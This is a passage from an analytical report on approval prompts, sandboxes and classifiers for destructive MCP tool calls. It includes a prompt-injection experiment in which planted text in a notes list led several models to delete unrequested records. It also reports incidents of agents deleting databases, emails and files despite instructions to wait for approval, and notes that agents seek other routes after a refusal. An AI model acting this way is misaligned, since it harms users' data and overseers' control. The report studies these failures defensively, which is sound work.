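Anthropic's Agent SDK, which was not among the 16, comes close to this. It blocks calls that need approval unless the developer sets a permission mode. The developer can allow tools in advance or supply a `canUseTool` function, which receives each request and returns a decision. The SDK sends some calls to this function even when an earlier rule would have allowed them, including calls to tools whose server requires user interaction.

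With refusing as the default, a developer's first program may not work until they have dealt with permissions. This gives a maintainer who wants a short introductory example a reason to avoid that default. However, an example that works without an approval step can become the basis of a real product, and nothing in its behaviour would show the developer that the step is missing.

The choice of SDK made little difference in the injection experiment. Yao and colleagues ran the same four susceptible models through four SDKs, and the planted instruction led to a deletion in 105 to 126 of the 240 runs on each SDK. Susceptibility varied far more between models, so a developer can't make up for a missing approval step by switching between these SDKs.

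### Sandboxes in place of prompts

Developers often say that constant prompts make agents tiresome to use. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) quotes a user who complained of clicking "Continue" "like it's my full-time job". Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied by pointing to an experimental setting that approves every tool call. Host makers have since looked for ways to reduce prompts without giving up all control.

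One approach is to limit the damage a command can do, so that fewer commands need approval. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access and allows them to write only in the current project and temporary folders. It prompts the user for approval when a command would exceed those limits. A sandbox works without relying on the user's attention or a model's judgement, even if the model follows a planted instruction.

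Sandboxes protect users less well from MCP tools than from shell commands. Microsoft notes that VS Code's sandbox restricts terminal commands but doesn't cover every tool. A remote notes server runs on someone else's computer, where the user's sandbox has no effect. A sandboxed local server may still need network access and a valid login, which would let it delete notes stored online. VS Code's exemption for sandboxed servers therefore makes more sense for a server that works with local files than for one that controls an online account.

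### Classifiers in place of prompts

A classifier can evaluate what a call means, which a sandbox can't. Claude Code's auto mode applies permission rules first, then allows reads and most edits within the project. It sends almost everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks Claude from deleting a stored resource that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name, unless a more specific rule applies.

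If the classifier applies that rule correctly, then in the notes example it should allow the deletion of "old draft", which the user named, and block the deletion of "tax records 2025", which the user never mentioned. Claude Code also leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so the planted text in the output of `list_notes` can't influence it directly.

Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, which the user has to turn on. It became easier to use in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced several settings with a single option, `--approve-for-me` (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Auto-review always denies actions it rates as critical risks. It allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization and no other rule forbids them.

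The two companies give their reviewers different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer typically sees relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages. This can help when the user's request depends on something in a file, such as "delete the notes on this list". But an instruction planted in a tool output may then reach the reviewer as well as the model it checks. Anthropic's approach reduces that risk, but its classifier may have to judge the same request without seeing the list.

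Auto-review relies on labels too, because it checks only actions that already need approval. If a false label lets `delete_note` skip the approval prompt, the call also skips the review.

Codex blocks an action if its reviewer times out or returns something unreadable, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no verdict. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. VS Code's optional "Assisted" mode involves the user sooner. A model reviews each call, and the user decides on any call it doesn't approve.

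The makers present classifiers mainly as a way to reduce interruptions, but Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations, and Microsoft warns that its model can make mistakes. Making auto mode the default is therefore questionable, because many users will never decide whether their operations are sensitive enough to need a manual check. The best defence of the default is that people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading, while a classifier checks every call equally closely.

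How well that defence works depends on how often classifiers let harmful calls through, which Yao and colleagues didn't measure. They identified Qwen Code's classifier in the source code but didn't test it against the planted instruction. They put calls checked by a classifier in a separate category from calls approved by a person and unapproved calls.

A classifier's approval also isn't the "explicit user consent" that the specification's opening page calls for hosts to obtain. The user may have agreed to let a model decide, but not to the deletion of a particular note. Errors are also harder to notice without a prompt, because the user may not learn of the call until they find the note missing.

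## How often does a destructive call reach no human at all?

When a host doesn't ask the user about a deletion, the server still might. To measure both sides together, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools in their server sample with each of the 41 open-source hosts. This gave 11,029 host–tool pairs, 6,725 of them with the 25 applications and the rest with SDKs. For each pair, they worked out from the code whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings.

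### How the researchers classified each pair

For each pair of host and tool, the host's behavior is considered first. If the host prompts the user before a call to the tool, that prompt determines the result. Otherwise the result depends on the server. A tool with its own approval page outside the protocol can request the user's approval on any host. A tool that uses elicitation can request it only if the host shows elicitation requests by default. If the host doesn't, a fail-closed tool refuses the call, and one that isn't fail-closed runs without approval.

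The table shows how this rule applies to three of the hosts. Zed prompts before calls but can't relay a server's question. Goose relays questions but has no prompt of its own, and Cline neither prompts nor relays questions.

| Design of the destructive tool | Zed | Goose | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation, or only a flag the model can set | Host asks | Runs unapproved | Runs unapproved |
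| Elicitation, but runs or accepts a flag if it can't ask | Host asks | Server asks | Runs unapproved |
| Elicitation, and refuses if it can't ask | Host asks, then the server refuses | Server asks | Server refuses |
| Approval page outside the protocol | Host asks first | Server asks | Server asks |

An SDK counts as not showing a server's questions if it can show them only through a handler the developer writes. Most pairs with Qwen Code, where a classifier judges the call, have their own category.

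Each tool counts in proportion to the number of registry tools it represents, while each host counts equally.

### Where the 60.7% comes from

| What happens by default | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host prompts the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks outside the protocol | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
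| A classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs with no approval step | 60.7% | 74.9% |

The host's default accounts for most of this result. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, so about 64% of pairs would run unapproved if servers never asked or refused. Servers do one or the other in 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.3% of pairs, which leaves:

64 − 3.3 = 60.7

In the full set, 32 of 41 hosts (78%) have no approval step. By the same calculation, servers lower the unapproved share by about three percentage points, to 74.9%.

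Both figures therefore depend heavily on which hosts are in the list, and the list is not a random sample. None of the 16 SDKs prompts the user by default, so including them raises the share by 14 points.

Adding the seven closed-source applications lowers the applications' share to 47.5%, almost entirely because they enlarge the denominator while adding almost no unapproved pairs. The original 25 applications contribute as many unapproved pairs as about 15.2 applications that never require approval, and 15.2 out of 32 is 47.5%. A person who uses only the closed-source applications therefore faces a very different risk from someone who uses LibreChat or Cline, and the combined average doesn't describe either person's risk well.

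The choice of tools matters less. The researchers' program had flagged all 269 tools. Including the destructive tools it missed raises the share for all hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%, close to the 78% that would result if servers never asked or refused.

None of these percentages is a share of calls or users. A heavily used tool can count the same as one that nobody uses, and a host with millions of users counts the same as a niche one. If most destructive calls go through hosts that ask for approval, the share of destructive calls made without it could be well below 60.7%. The share could also be higher, because users who have chosen "always allow" no longer see the prompts those hosts normally show.

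Users and operators can also make the defaults stricter. Notion, which makes software for shared documents, tells users of its MCP server to enable confirmation before actions that change content. This could protect users who read the advice and whose host has such a setting. But Notion, as the server's operator, is relying on the host for a check that many hosts leave off.

### What happened when the researchers ran the software

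Yao and colleagues also ran some of the hosts against their notes server, which kept notes in memory so that no real data was at risk. They read the outcomes from the server's log rather than from the model's account of what it had done.

In the first set of runs, the user asked to delete a note called "old draft". The coding agent opencode deleted it without asking for confirmation, as did programs built with four SDKs: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain's MCP adapters, mcp-use and fast-agent. The researchers then tried a version of the server that refuses to delete anything unless the user confirms through elicitation. Only fast-agent showed the user the question. The other four had not declared support for elicitation, so the server refused the deletion even though the user had requested it.

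The second set of runs was the injection experiment, in which the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The researchers ran the four SDKs with five low-cost models and four forms of planted text, repeating each combination five times, for 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 runs per model.

They did this under three conditions, for 240 runs per model. In one, the server required no confirmation. In the other two, it required `confirm=true`, and the planted text mentioned that flag in only one of them.

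| Model | Runs with an attempt, no confirmation (of 80) | Unwanted deletions, all conditions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 153 |
| Mistral Small | 43 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models deleted the tax records in 479 of their 960 runs, or about half. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to. Across all five models, the share is 479 of 1,200, or 40%.

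When the server had no confirmation, only the model's refusal to follow the planted text protected the tax records. The flag added little protection because the models set it themselves in most attempts.

The figure of about half is an average over very different models. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, accounts for 45% of the deletions, and the share for the other three susceptible models is 37%. Low cost alone doesn't explain the failures, since DeepSeek's model was also cheap. But Yao and colleagues tested no leading model, so their results don't show how often one would follow the same text.

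All of these runs also contained an attack. The 479 deletions show what can happen when a planted instruction reaches a susceptible model on a host without an approval step, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. A host with an approval step would have given the user a chance to refuse.

### What different defaults would do

Yao and colleagues used the same pairs to calculate what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives the share for the 25 applications, with the share for all 41 hosts in brackets. The last column covers tools that the program flagged as possibly destructive but the coders judged harmless.

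| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless flagged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% (74.9%) | 0.7% (0.8%) | 32.5% (19.9%) |
| Every host shows elicitation requests | 56.7% (69.1%) | 0% (0%) | 35.2% (23.7%) |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% (5.4%) | 0.7% (0.8%) | 82.6% (82.4%) |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% (0%) | 71.0% (79.4%) | 32.5% (19.9%) |

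(The refusals in the first row are slightly higher than in the earlier table because they include calls that the host had already prompted for.)

If every application supported elicitation, the unapproved share for applications would fall by only four percentage points. Most destructive tools never send the user a question, so their hosts would have nothing to relay. On the 16 applications without an approval step, almost nine in ten pairs would still run without approval.

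Prompting for every tool without a safe label would have a far larger effect. Every host would then follow the same rule, so the result is the same for applications as for all hosts. The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which the coders judged the tool destructive, the server doesn't confirm the call, and its labels describe the tool as read-only or non-destructive. Some developers may have applied those labels honestly, since the schema lets them describe a payment as non-destructive. A host that skipped the prompt only for read-only tools would also prompt in these cases, but it would prompt more often overall.

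The 5.4% figure is probably too low for the registry as a whole. When the researchers included the destructive tools that their program missed, the share for all hosts rose to at least 10.6%. It could be higher, because they assumed that tools the program never extracted had no labels and would therefore trigger a prompt.

The calculation also takes every label at face value, which fits the study's assumption of honest servers.

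This rule would also greatly increase unnecessary prompts. For harmless flagged tools on the 25 applications, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures cover only 97 tools that the program had flagged as dangerous, for example because "send" or "delete" appeared in their names, so they don't apply to harmless tools in general. A tool such as `list_notes` would normally not be flagged, but it would still trigger a prompt unless its author had labelled it. Many authors don't label their tools, so the host would also ask about a lot of ordinary reads.

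If every destructive tool failed closed, none would run without approval, but the server would refuse in 71.0% of tool-application pairs because 18 of the 25 applications (72%) don't show elicitation requests by default. The refusal rate is slightly below 72% because the researchers exempted the few tools that can ask the user outside the protocol.

### Refusals after the user has said yes

Some of those refusals would stop calls that nobody had approved, as failing closed is meant to do, but others would stop calls that a person had just allowed.

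Suppose a user in Zed allows the deletion of "old draft" on a notes server that fails closed. Zed can't show the user the server's question or tell the server that the user has already approved the deletion. The server therefore can't distinguish this call from one that Cline sent without asking anyone, so it has to refuse both or allow both.

Yao and colleagues put these needless refusals at 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts. They come from the six hosts that prompt the user but can't relay a server's question. Those six are 14.6% of the hosts, and the tools with an approval page outside the protocol account for the difference. All six are applications, so the rate for the 25 applications is about 24% of pairs. If every tool failed closed, roughly a third of the refusals on those 25 applications would reach a user who had already agreed to the call.

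These refusals give even a careful server author a reason to fail open, but Cline users would then lose their only check. Yao and colleagues propose a way for hosts to declare that they obtain approval, which would let the server treat those hosts differently from hosts that don't.

VS Code can show both its own dialog and the server's question, so it avoids the refusal but may prompt the user twice about the same deletion.

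### Recorded cases of destruction

The pairing identifies calls that could run without approval. Clear public records of an MCP tool destroying data this way are hard to find, although there are many reports of AI agents deleting things in other ways.

*AI Agents on Client Sites* (Dubey, 2026) describes the closest case, a small incident on 29 November 2026 at Wbcom Designs, a firm that works on WordPress sites. A publishing agent called one of the firm's own blog tools with its default settings, and the tool deleted the old featured images on ten posts. The posts still used those images as banners, so the banners broke. The article's summary recommends "MCP tool defaults that preview first", which suggests the tool was an MCP tool, but the account of the incident refers to it only as a blog tool.

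It is also uncertain whether this counts as a call that reached no human. Dubey compares the incident to one in which a person approves a plan to replace an image without knowing that the tool will also delete the old one, and so approves the task but not the deletion.

Better-known cases happened outside MCP. In April 2026, a coding agent in Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to call the hosting company's API directly. The call didn't pass through an MCP server, so a confirmation step in one would not have stopped it.

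In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and that the agent had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The incident involved Replit's own agent and platform, so it is not evidence about MCP tools.

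*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews the Replit case and two others. An agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. The paper does not establish whether the deletions went through a structured tool or a shell command. In the third case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a user's home directory with a shell command.

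In the Replit and OpenClaw cases, each user had told the agent to wait for approval, but the agent could act without it. An approval step in the host would block the call until the user approved it, even if the model had lost the instruction or failed to follow it.

Most incidents in larger collections also involve damage done through built-in tools and the command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which describe confirmed harm. In 80 of the 290, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) lists 188 cases in which an AI system caused harm without an attacker. It counts 65 cases of deletion or code destruction, almost all involving a coding agent with shell or repository access and no confirmation step. Halamish and Tokarev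 work for Cyera, which sells data security products, and they acknowledge that public reports favour dramatic incidents.

Some published examples are demonstrations, even when their titles resemble news. In *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, Migdal (2026) describes a security company's controlled demo in which an agent deleted a table of insurance claims after loading a file of instructions for handling work tickets. The demo shows that an agent with database access can follow such instructions, but no customer lost any claims.

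*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates demonstrations from actual harm. The registry contains 487 records of agent-related events and classifies them by the part of the system involved, with MCP servers as one of twelve categories. Ninety-two records describe failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused actual harm. This supports treating a misread task as a danger in its own right, alongside prompt injection.

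We can't tell from the registry how often an approval step would have helped. Its sources don't report what happened to any safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in all of them. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those with approval-gated agents and 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this difference as an effect of autonomy. Of the 25 approval-gated records, 23 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm to anyone.

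Better records would need information from both servers and hosts. The insurance paper's test for destruction without consent requires a declaration from the provider that the tool is destructive and a record that it ran without prior authorization. Under MCP, the declaration would come from a server's labels and the record from the host.

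## What can still go wrong when the user is asked?

An approval step gives the user a chance to stop a call, but the user still has to notice the problem. Yao and colleagues counted a prompt from the host as human approval but didn't measure whether anyone reads it. A user may click "allow" without reading the dialog, or may read it carefully and still approve a call they should have stopped because the dialog leaves out important details.

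### What the dialog leaves out

A dialog that shows a tool's name and arguments describes the request but not its effects. Coding agents have the same problem with shell commands. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it also means approving whatever code the script contains.

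An MCP tool's code is on the server, so the user and the model both have to rely on the author's description of it. Suppose a notes server has a tool called `archive_note` that is described as moving a note out of the main list, but a bug makes it delete the note. The user asks the model to tidy up without deleting anything, so the model picks this tool. It explains its choice in the words of the description, and the dialog shows a harmless-looking name. The explanation and the dialog agree because both repeat what the author wrote. A false `readOnlyHint` can keep the dialog from appearing, but even when it does appear, it doesn't protect the user if the description is false.

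Even honest descriptions can be hard to interpret. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a language model could work out what a tool does from its name, description and input schema. The 100 tools tested included deliberately ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90% of the tools and on the full set of actions for 69%. The annotators read only the same text, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the code does.

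### Tools that change after approval

A saved approval can remain in force after the tool it covers has changed. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notifications SHOULD send one to subscribed clients, which can then fetch the list again. The protocol's tools page has no instruction for the host to ask for consent again, even if the new definition lets a tool do more. A host that stores approvals under the tool's name, as Codex does, could therefore apply an old approval to a new definition.

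The July 2026 revision also lets clients reuse a tool list for a limited time. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, but lets them change their tools before that time is up. Suppose the notes server sends its list at noon with a limit of five minutes, and at 12:02 its author releases the faulty version of `archive_note` with a new description. At 12:03 the host may still show the user the old description, and if the user approves, the new code runs. If the client has subscribed to change notifications and the server sends one, the cached list becomes invalid at once.

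According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page, servers built with the official Python SDK set the limit to zero by default, but each client decides whether to follow it. A short limit helps the host show the current description, but it doesn't make the host tell the user about changes. The page has no rule about consent either.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) tested a server whose `read_file` tool changed during a session. The new version dropped a sandbox restriction and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description. The server announced the change. Software built with the official Python SDK ignored the announcement unless its developer had written a handler for it, and it sent a call that only the new version would accept. The security scanner mcp-scan gave no warning because it compared only descriptions. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor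 doesn't explain what happens to an approval when a tool changes.

Some changes to a server affect arguments that the user never sees. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) found that if a call to GitHub's MCP server gives only a name for a new repository, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. A user could approve creating a repository called "payroll" while version 1.4 is running, but the repository would be public if the operator rolled the server back to version 1.3 before the call arrived.

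A host could detect that difference by comparing the two definitions, but the comparison would miss a change made only in the code. One version of DBHub, a database server, let a call change data in read-only mode, while a later version rejected the same call.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official registry, found that 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. Most of these changes may be harmless, but 4.2% had moved to a different host address, and the registry had no way to inform users who had already installed them. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so the census could not count changes to individual tools.

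The US National Security Agency (NSA) also warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server a user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without new approval, and that users often don't learn of the change. The agency cites a demonstration in which a malicious server that was harmless when installed later exposed a user's WhatsApp messages.

Asking the user again after every change would catch more of these cases but add prompts. *SchemaCaps* estimates that this rule would have required 2,004 new approvals for the existing tools it studied, 807 of them for changes to a title or description alone. Those changes can matter too, because the model reads the description.

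### Two harmless tools in one session

A user may understand each tool call and still miss the danger of combining them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post on annotations applies the idea to MCP, where users routinely combine tools from several servers.

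Suppose a user connects one company's mail server, which offers `search_mail`, and another company's browsing server, which offers `fetch_page`.

| | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mail tool exposes the model to untrusted content because anyone can email the user, but it can't send data out. The browsing tool can, because a web address can carry text to the site, though the tool has no private data of its own to send. With both connected, an instruction planted in one email could lead the model to reveal the contents of another.

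Neither server can detect the combination, because the mail server receives only a search and the browsing server only a request for a page. The host handles both calls, but its dialog describes only one, so the user would see a request to open a web address with no indication that part of it came from an email. A careful user might spot private text in the address, but long addresses are common and hard to read.

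On some hosts, the user wouldn't see a dialog at all, even if every label were accurate. Both tools only read, so their developers can correctly label them read-only and non-destructive. Those labels cover what a tool changes, not where the data goes. With them, Codex CLI would run both tools without asking by default, and the Claude apps can also run read-only tools without confirming each call.

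`openWorldHint` is more relevant, and the maintainers suggest a client could use it to detect a risky combination of tools. But the mail server's author could reasonably regard a mailbox as a closed world, even though it is full of text from strangers.

Combinations of actions can also go wrong without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each booking is within the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. A user who saw a separate dialog for each booking would have to add up the prices to notice the problem.

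A refusal is similarly limited because it applies only to one call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. If a user refuses `delete_note`, the model might next propose an `update_note` call that erases the note's text, and the dialog for that call could look less alarming than the first.

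### Whether people read the prompts

Users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful user will approve 97 of every 100 prompts if 97 are for commands they want. Users do reject requests in some dialogs. Anthropic points out that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may do so because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous.

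A better test is to include a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

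Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. That leaves 110 commands that neither blocked, so a host using both checks would still have let through about one in ten.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the set-up may have made people look less careful than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The fall to 5% also doesn't prove that the earlier prompts caused the inattention, since people who click quickly may get through more prompts. The test used shell commands, so the rate for MCP calls could differ. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care, and more than six in seven still approved the command.

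The classifier makes mistakes about consent too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

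Many people also turn prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This doesn't necessarily mean they trust the agent. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, and the study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A host that infers what the user wants from repeated approvals could therefore be relying on clicks the user made without thinking.

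Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another relied on automatic review. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

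The group with rules saw fewer prompts than the group that reviewed every action (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the share of overreach it blocked was 20 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

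These results suggest that fewer prompts may not make people more careful. The study can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because its three designs differed in several ways. Some participants may also have been happy with an extra action outside the assigned task. But many people approved an action the user never requested, even when they weren't facing hundreds of prompts.

Older research on browsers suggests that warnings can work, though people ignore some more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections.

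Approval prompts for MCP tools are usually less specific than malware warnings, and users may see far more of them. If every host prompted for tools without a safe label, as in Yao and colleagues' calculation, fewer destructive calls would run without a prompt. But if people approved those prompts by habit, the number of unwanted deletions might fall much less.

### One approval and two payments

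Even an informed, attentive user approves only the request, and the outcome may differ. Suppose the user allows a `send_payment` call for an invoice. The server sends the money but its reply gets lost, so the agent's software can't tell that the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish between what happened in the world and what the software can observe.

The agent can continue in three ways, and each may be wrong. If it repeats the call, the supplier may be paid twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may recover money it never sent. Asking the user to approve a second attempt doesn't resolve this, because the user doesn't know whether the first payment worked either. The new dialog shows the same invoice and amount, and the user may well conclude from it that the first attempt failed.

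Current rules make this situation harder to avoid. Before July 2026, a client could resume a broken response stream and collect the messages it had missed. The protocol no longer has this feature, and its list of changes states that clients MUST send the lost request again with a new ID, with no exception for payments. This may only mean that if the result is still needed, the client has to start again rather than resume. But a developer who takes it literally could build a client that repeats `send_payment` automatically, without a second dialog. The server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat, because the ID is new.

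That reading also conflicts with the maintainers' advice on annotations, which treats `idempotentHint` as the sign that a failed call is safe to retry. The NSA had warned in May that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

A user who approves a payment and then changes their mind can't count on stopping it. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page requires the server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation, but only recommends (SHOULD) that it stop work "as soon as practical", by which time the money may have gone.

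The duplicate payment is the first of eight problems in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. Most of them can occur even if every tool call succeeds. A missing effect or an orphaned compensation happens when a call has no effect and the agent doesn't know it.

| Problem | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent retries after a lost reply and pays twice | A way to recognise a repeated request |
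| Missing effect | The agent completes an order, wrongly assuming the payment worked | A reliable answer about whether an action happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent gets a refund for a payment that never happened | A check of the outcome before undoing anything |
| Uncompensated residue | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket | A way to undo an action or hold it back |
| Premature externalization | A job offer goes out before approval, which the employer then refuses | A preview or provisional hold |
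| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | A record of which actions depend on others |
| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | A way to order changes to shared resources |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see an action's effects, and when |

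MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the eight capabilities in the last column. `idempotentHint` comes closest, but it doesn't let the server recognise a repeated call. A tool author can add an argument for a unique payment number, but a host would have to handle that argument separately for each tool. Trofimov and Novikov derived the catalogue by reasoning about possible sequences of events, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

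Tasks, now an official extension to the protocol, partly fill this gap by giving the client a handle for checking on a long-running job. Based on the earlier experimental version, Trofimov and Novikov note that the client can lose the reply containing the handle. The client then doesn't know whether the server created the task.

### Repeating a call after the user answers

Elicitation requires the client to send the same call twice. The server normally still pays only once, because it answers the first call with a question and pays only after the second. This depends on the tool's developer putting the question before any action. The Model Context Protocol treats the second call as an independent request, so a tool that reserves funds before asking the user could reserve them again when the second call arrives.

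The risk is greater after the user has said yes. If the server pays and its reply gets lost, the client may send the same answer and `requestState` again. The recommended checks don't prevent reuse before the state expires, so a server with only those checks would pay again, with what looks like the user's approval. Under the specification, servers that need each state to work only once MUST enforce that themselves.

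A server can also use the state to help prevent a second payment. It could put a payment number in the state, record the number when it pays, and answer any repeat with the original receipt. Storing those numbers would give up some of the simplicity of the stateless design. If the client instead starts again with a fresh call, the server will issue a new number and the user will see the same question again.

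## What changes would close the gaps, and who would bear the cost?

The quickest remedy, which needs no change to the protocol, is for hosts to prompt by default for every tool without a safe label. Yao and colleagues calculated that most of the destructive calls that now run unapproved would then go to a person first. The burden would fall on users, who would see more prompts, and many of them approve prompts without noticing the danger. Other remedies aim to make prompts rarer or more informative, or to limit the damage when a prompt fails to stop a harmful call.

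### Richer labels for tools

None of the four existing hints marks private data, so a host can't tell from them that `search_mail` and `fetch_page` are risky together. The Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post on annotations lists five proposals for new labels. Each is a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the design document required to change the protocol.

The last column of the table applies the maintainers' hint-or-contract test. For the last three proposals, the result is based on their names. The maintainers think that contracts, which are useful only if they are true, belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

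| SEP | What it would label | Status in March 2026 | Hint or contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Sensitive data and untrusted content | Draft | A hint if it only adds checks |
| 1984 | A broad set of properties for company policies and user interfaces | Draft | Depends on the property |
| 1561, `unsafeOutputHint` | Tools whose output may be unsafe | Proposal | A hint, because it is a warning |
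| 1560, `secretHint` | Tools that involve secrets | Proposal | A hint, because it is a warning |
| 1487, `trustedHint` | Something the host may trust | Proposal | A contract |

`trustedHint` fails the test most clearly, because a dishonest operator would set it too. A host would need outside evidence before acting on the hint, and that evidence would make the hint almost unnecessary.

Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 after finding gaps when using MCP in production. The proposal would put labels on a tool's results as well as on the tool. The mail server could mark the results of `search_mail` as private and untrusted, and the host would keep those labels for the rest of the session. If the model then called `fetch_page`, the host could prompt the user first, even though both tools only read data.

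Marking results works as a hint while the marks only add prompts, because a missing mark leaves the user no worse off than today. If a host skipped a prompt because no result had been marked, a single server that failed to mark its results could defeat the check. Another difficulty is that the sensitivity level can only rise during a session, so a user who checks email in the morning might face a prompt for every web page that afternoon.

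Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, raised a different objection to an early draft of SEP-1984. He couldn't see "exactly how a client would behave differently" in response to the draft's labels. If no host acts on a label, server authors will have added it for nothing.

Server developers would do most of the work of adding richer labels, since they would have to classify data as well as actions. Many don't fill in the existing hints. Host developers would have to track the labels across every server in a session.

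SEP-1862, a related draft, would let a server label each call to a tool separately, instead of using one label for every call. Before running `execute_sql`, the host would send the server the query and get back the labels for that query alone. A query that only reads data could then run without prompting the user. This adds a round trip, and the host still has to trust the server's labels.

### How far the proposals have got

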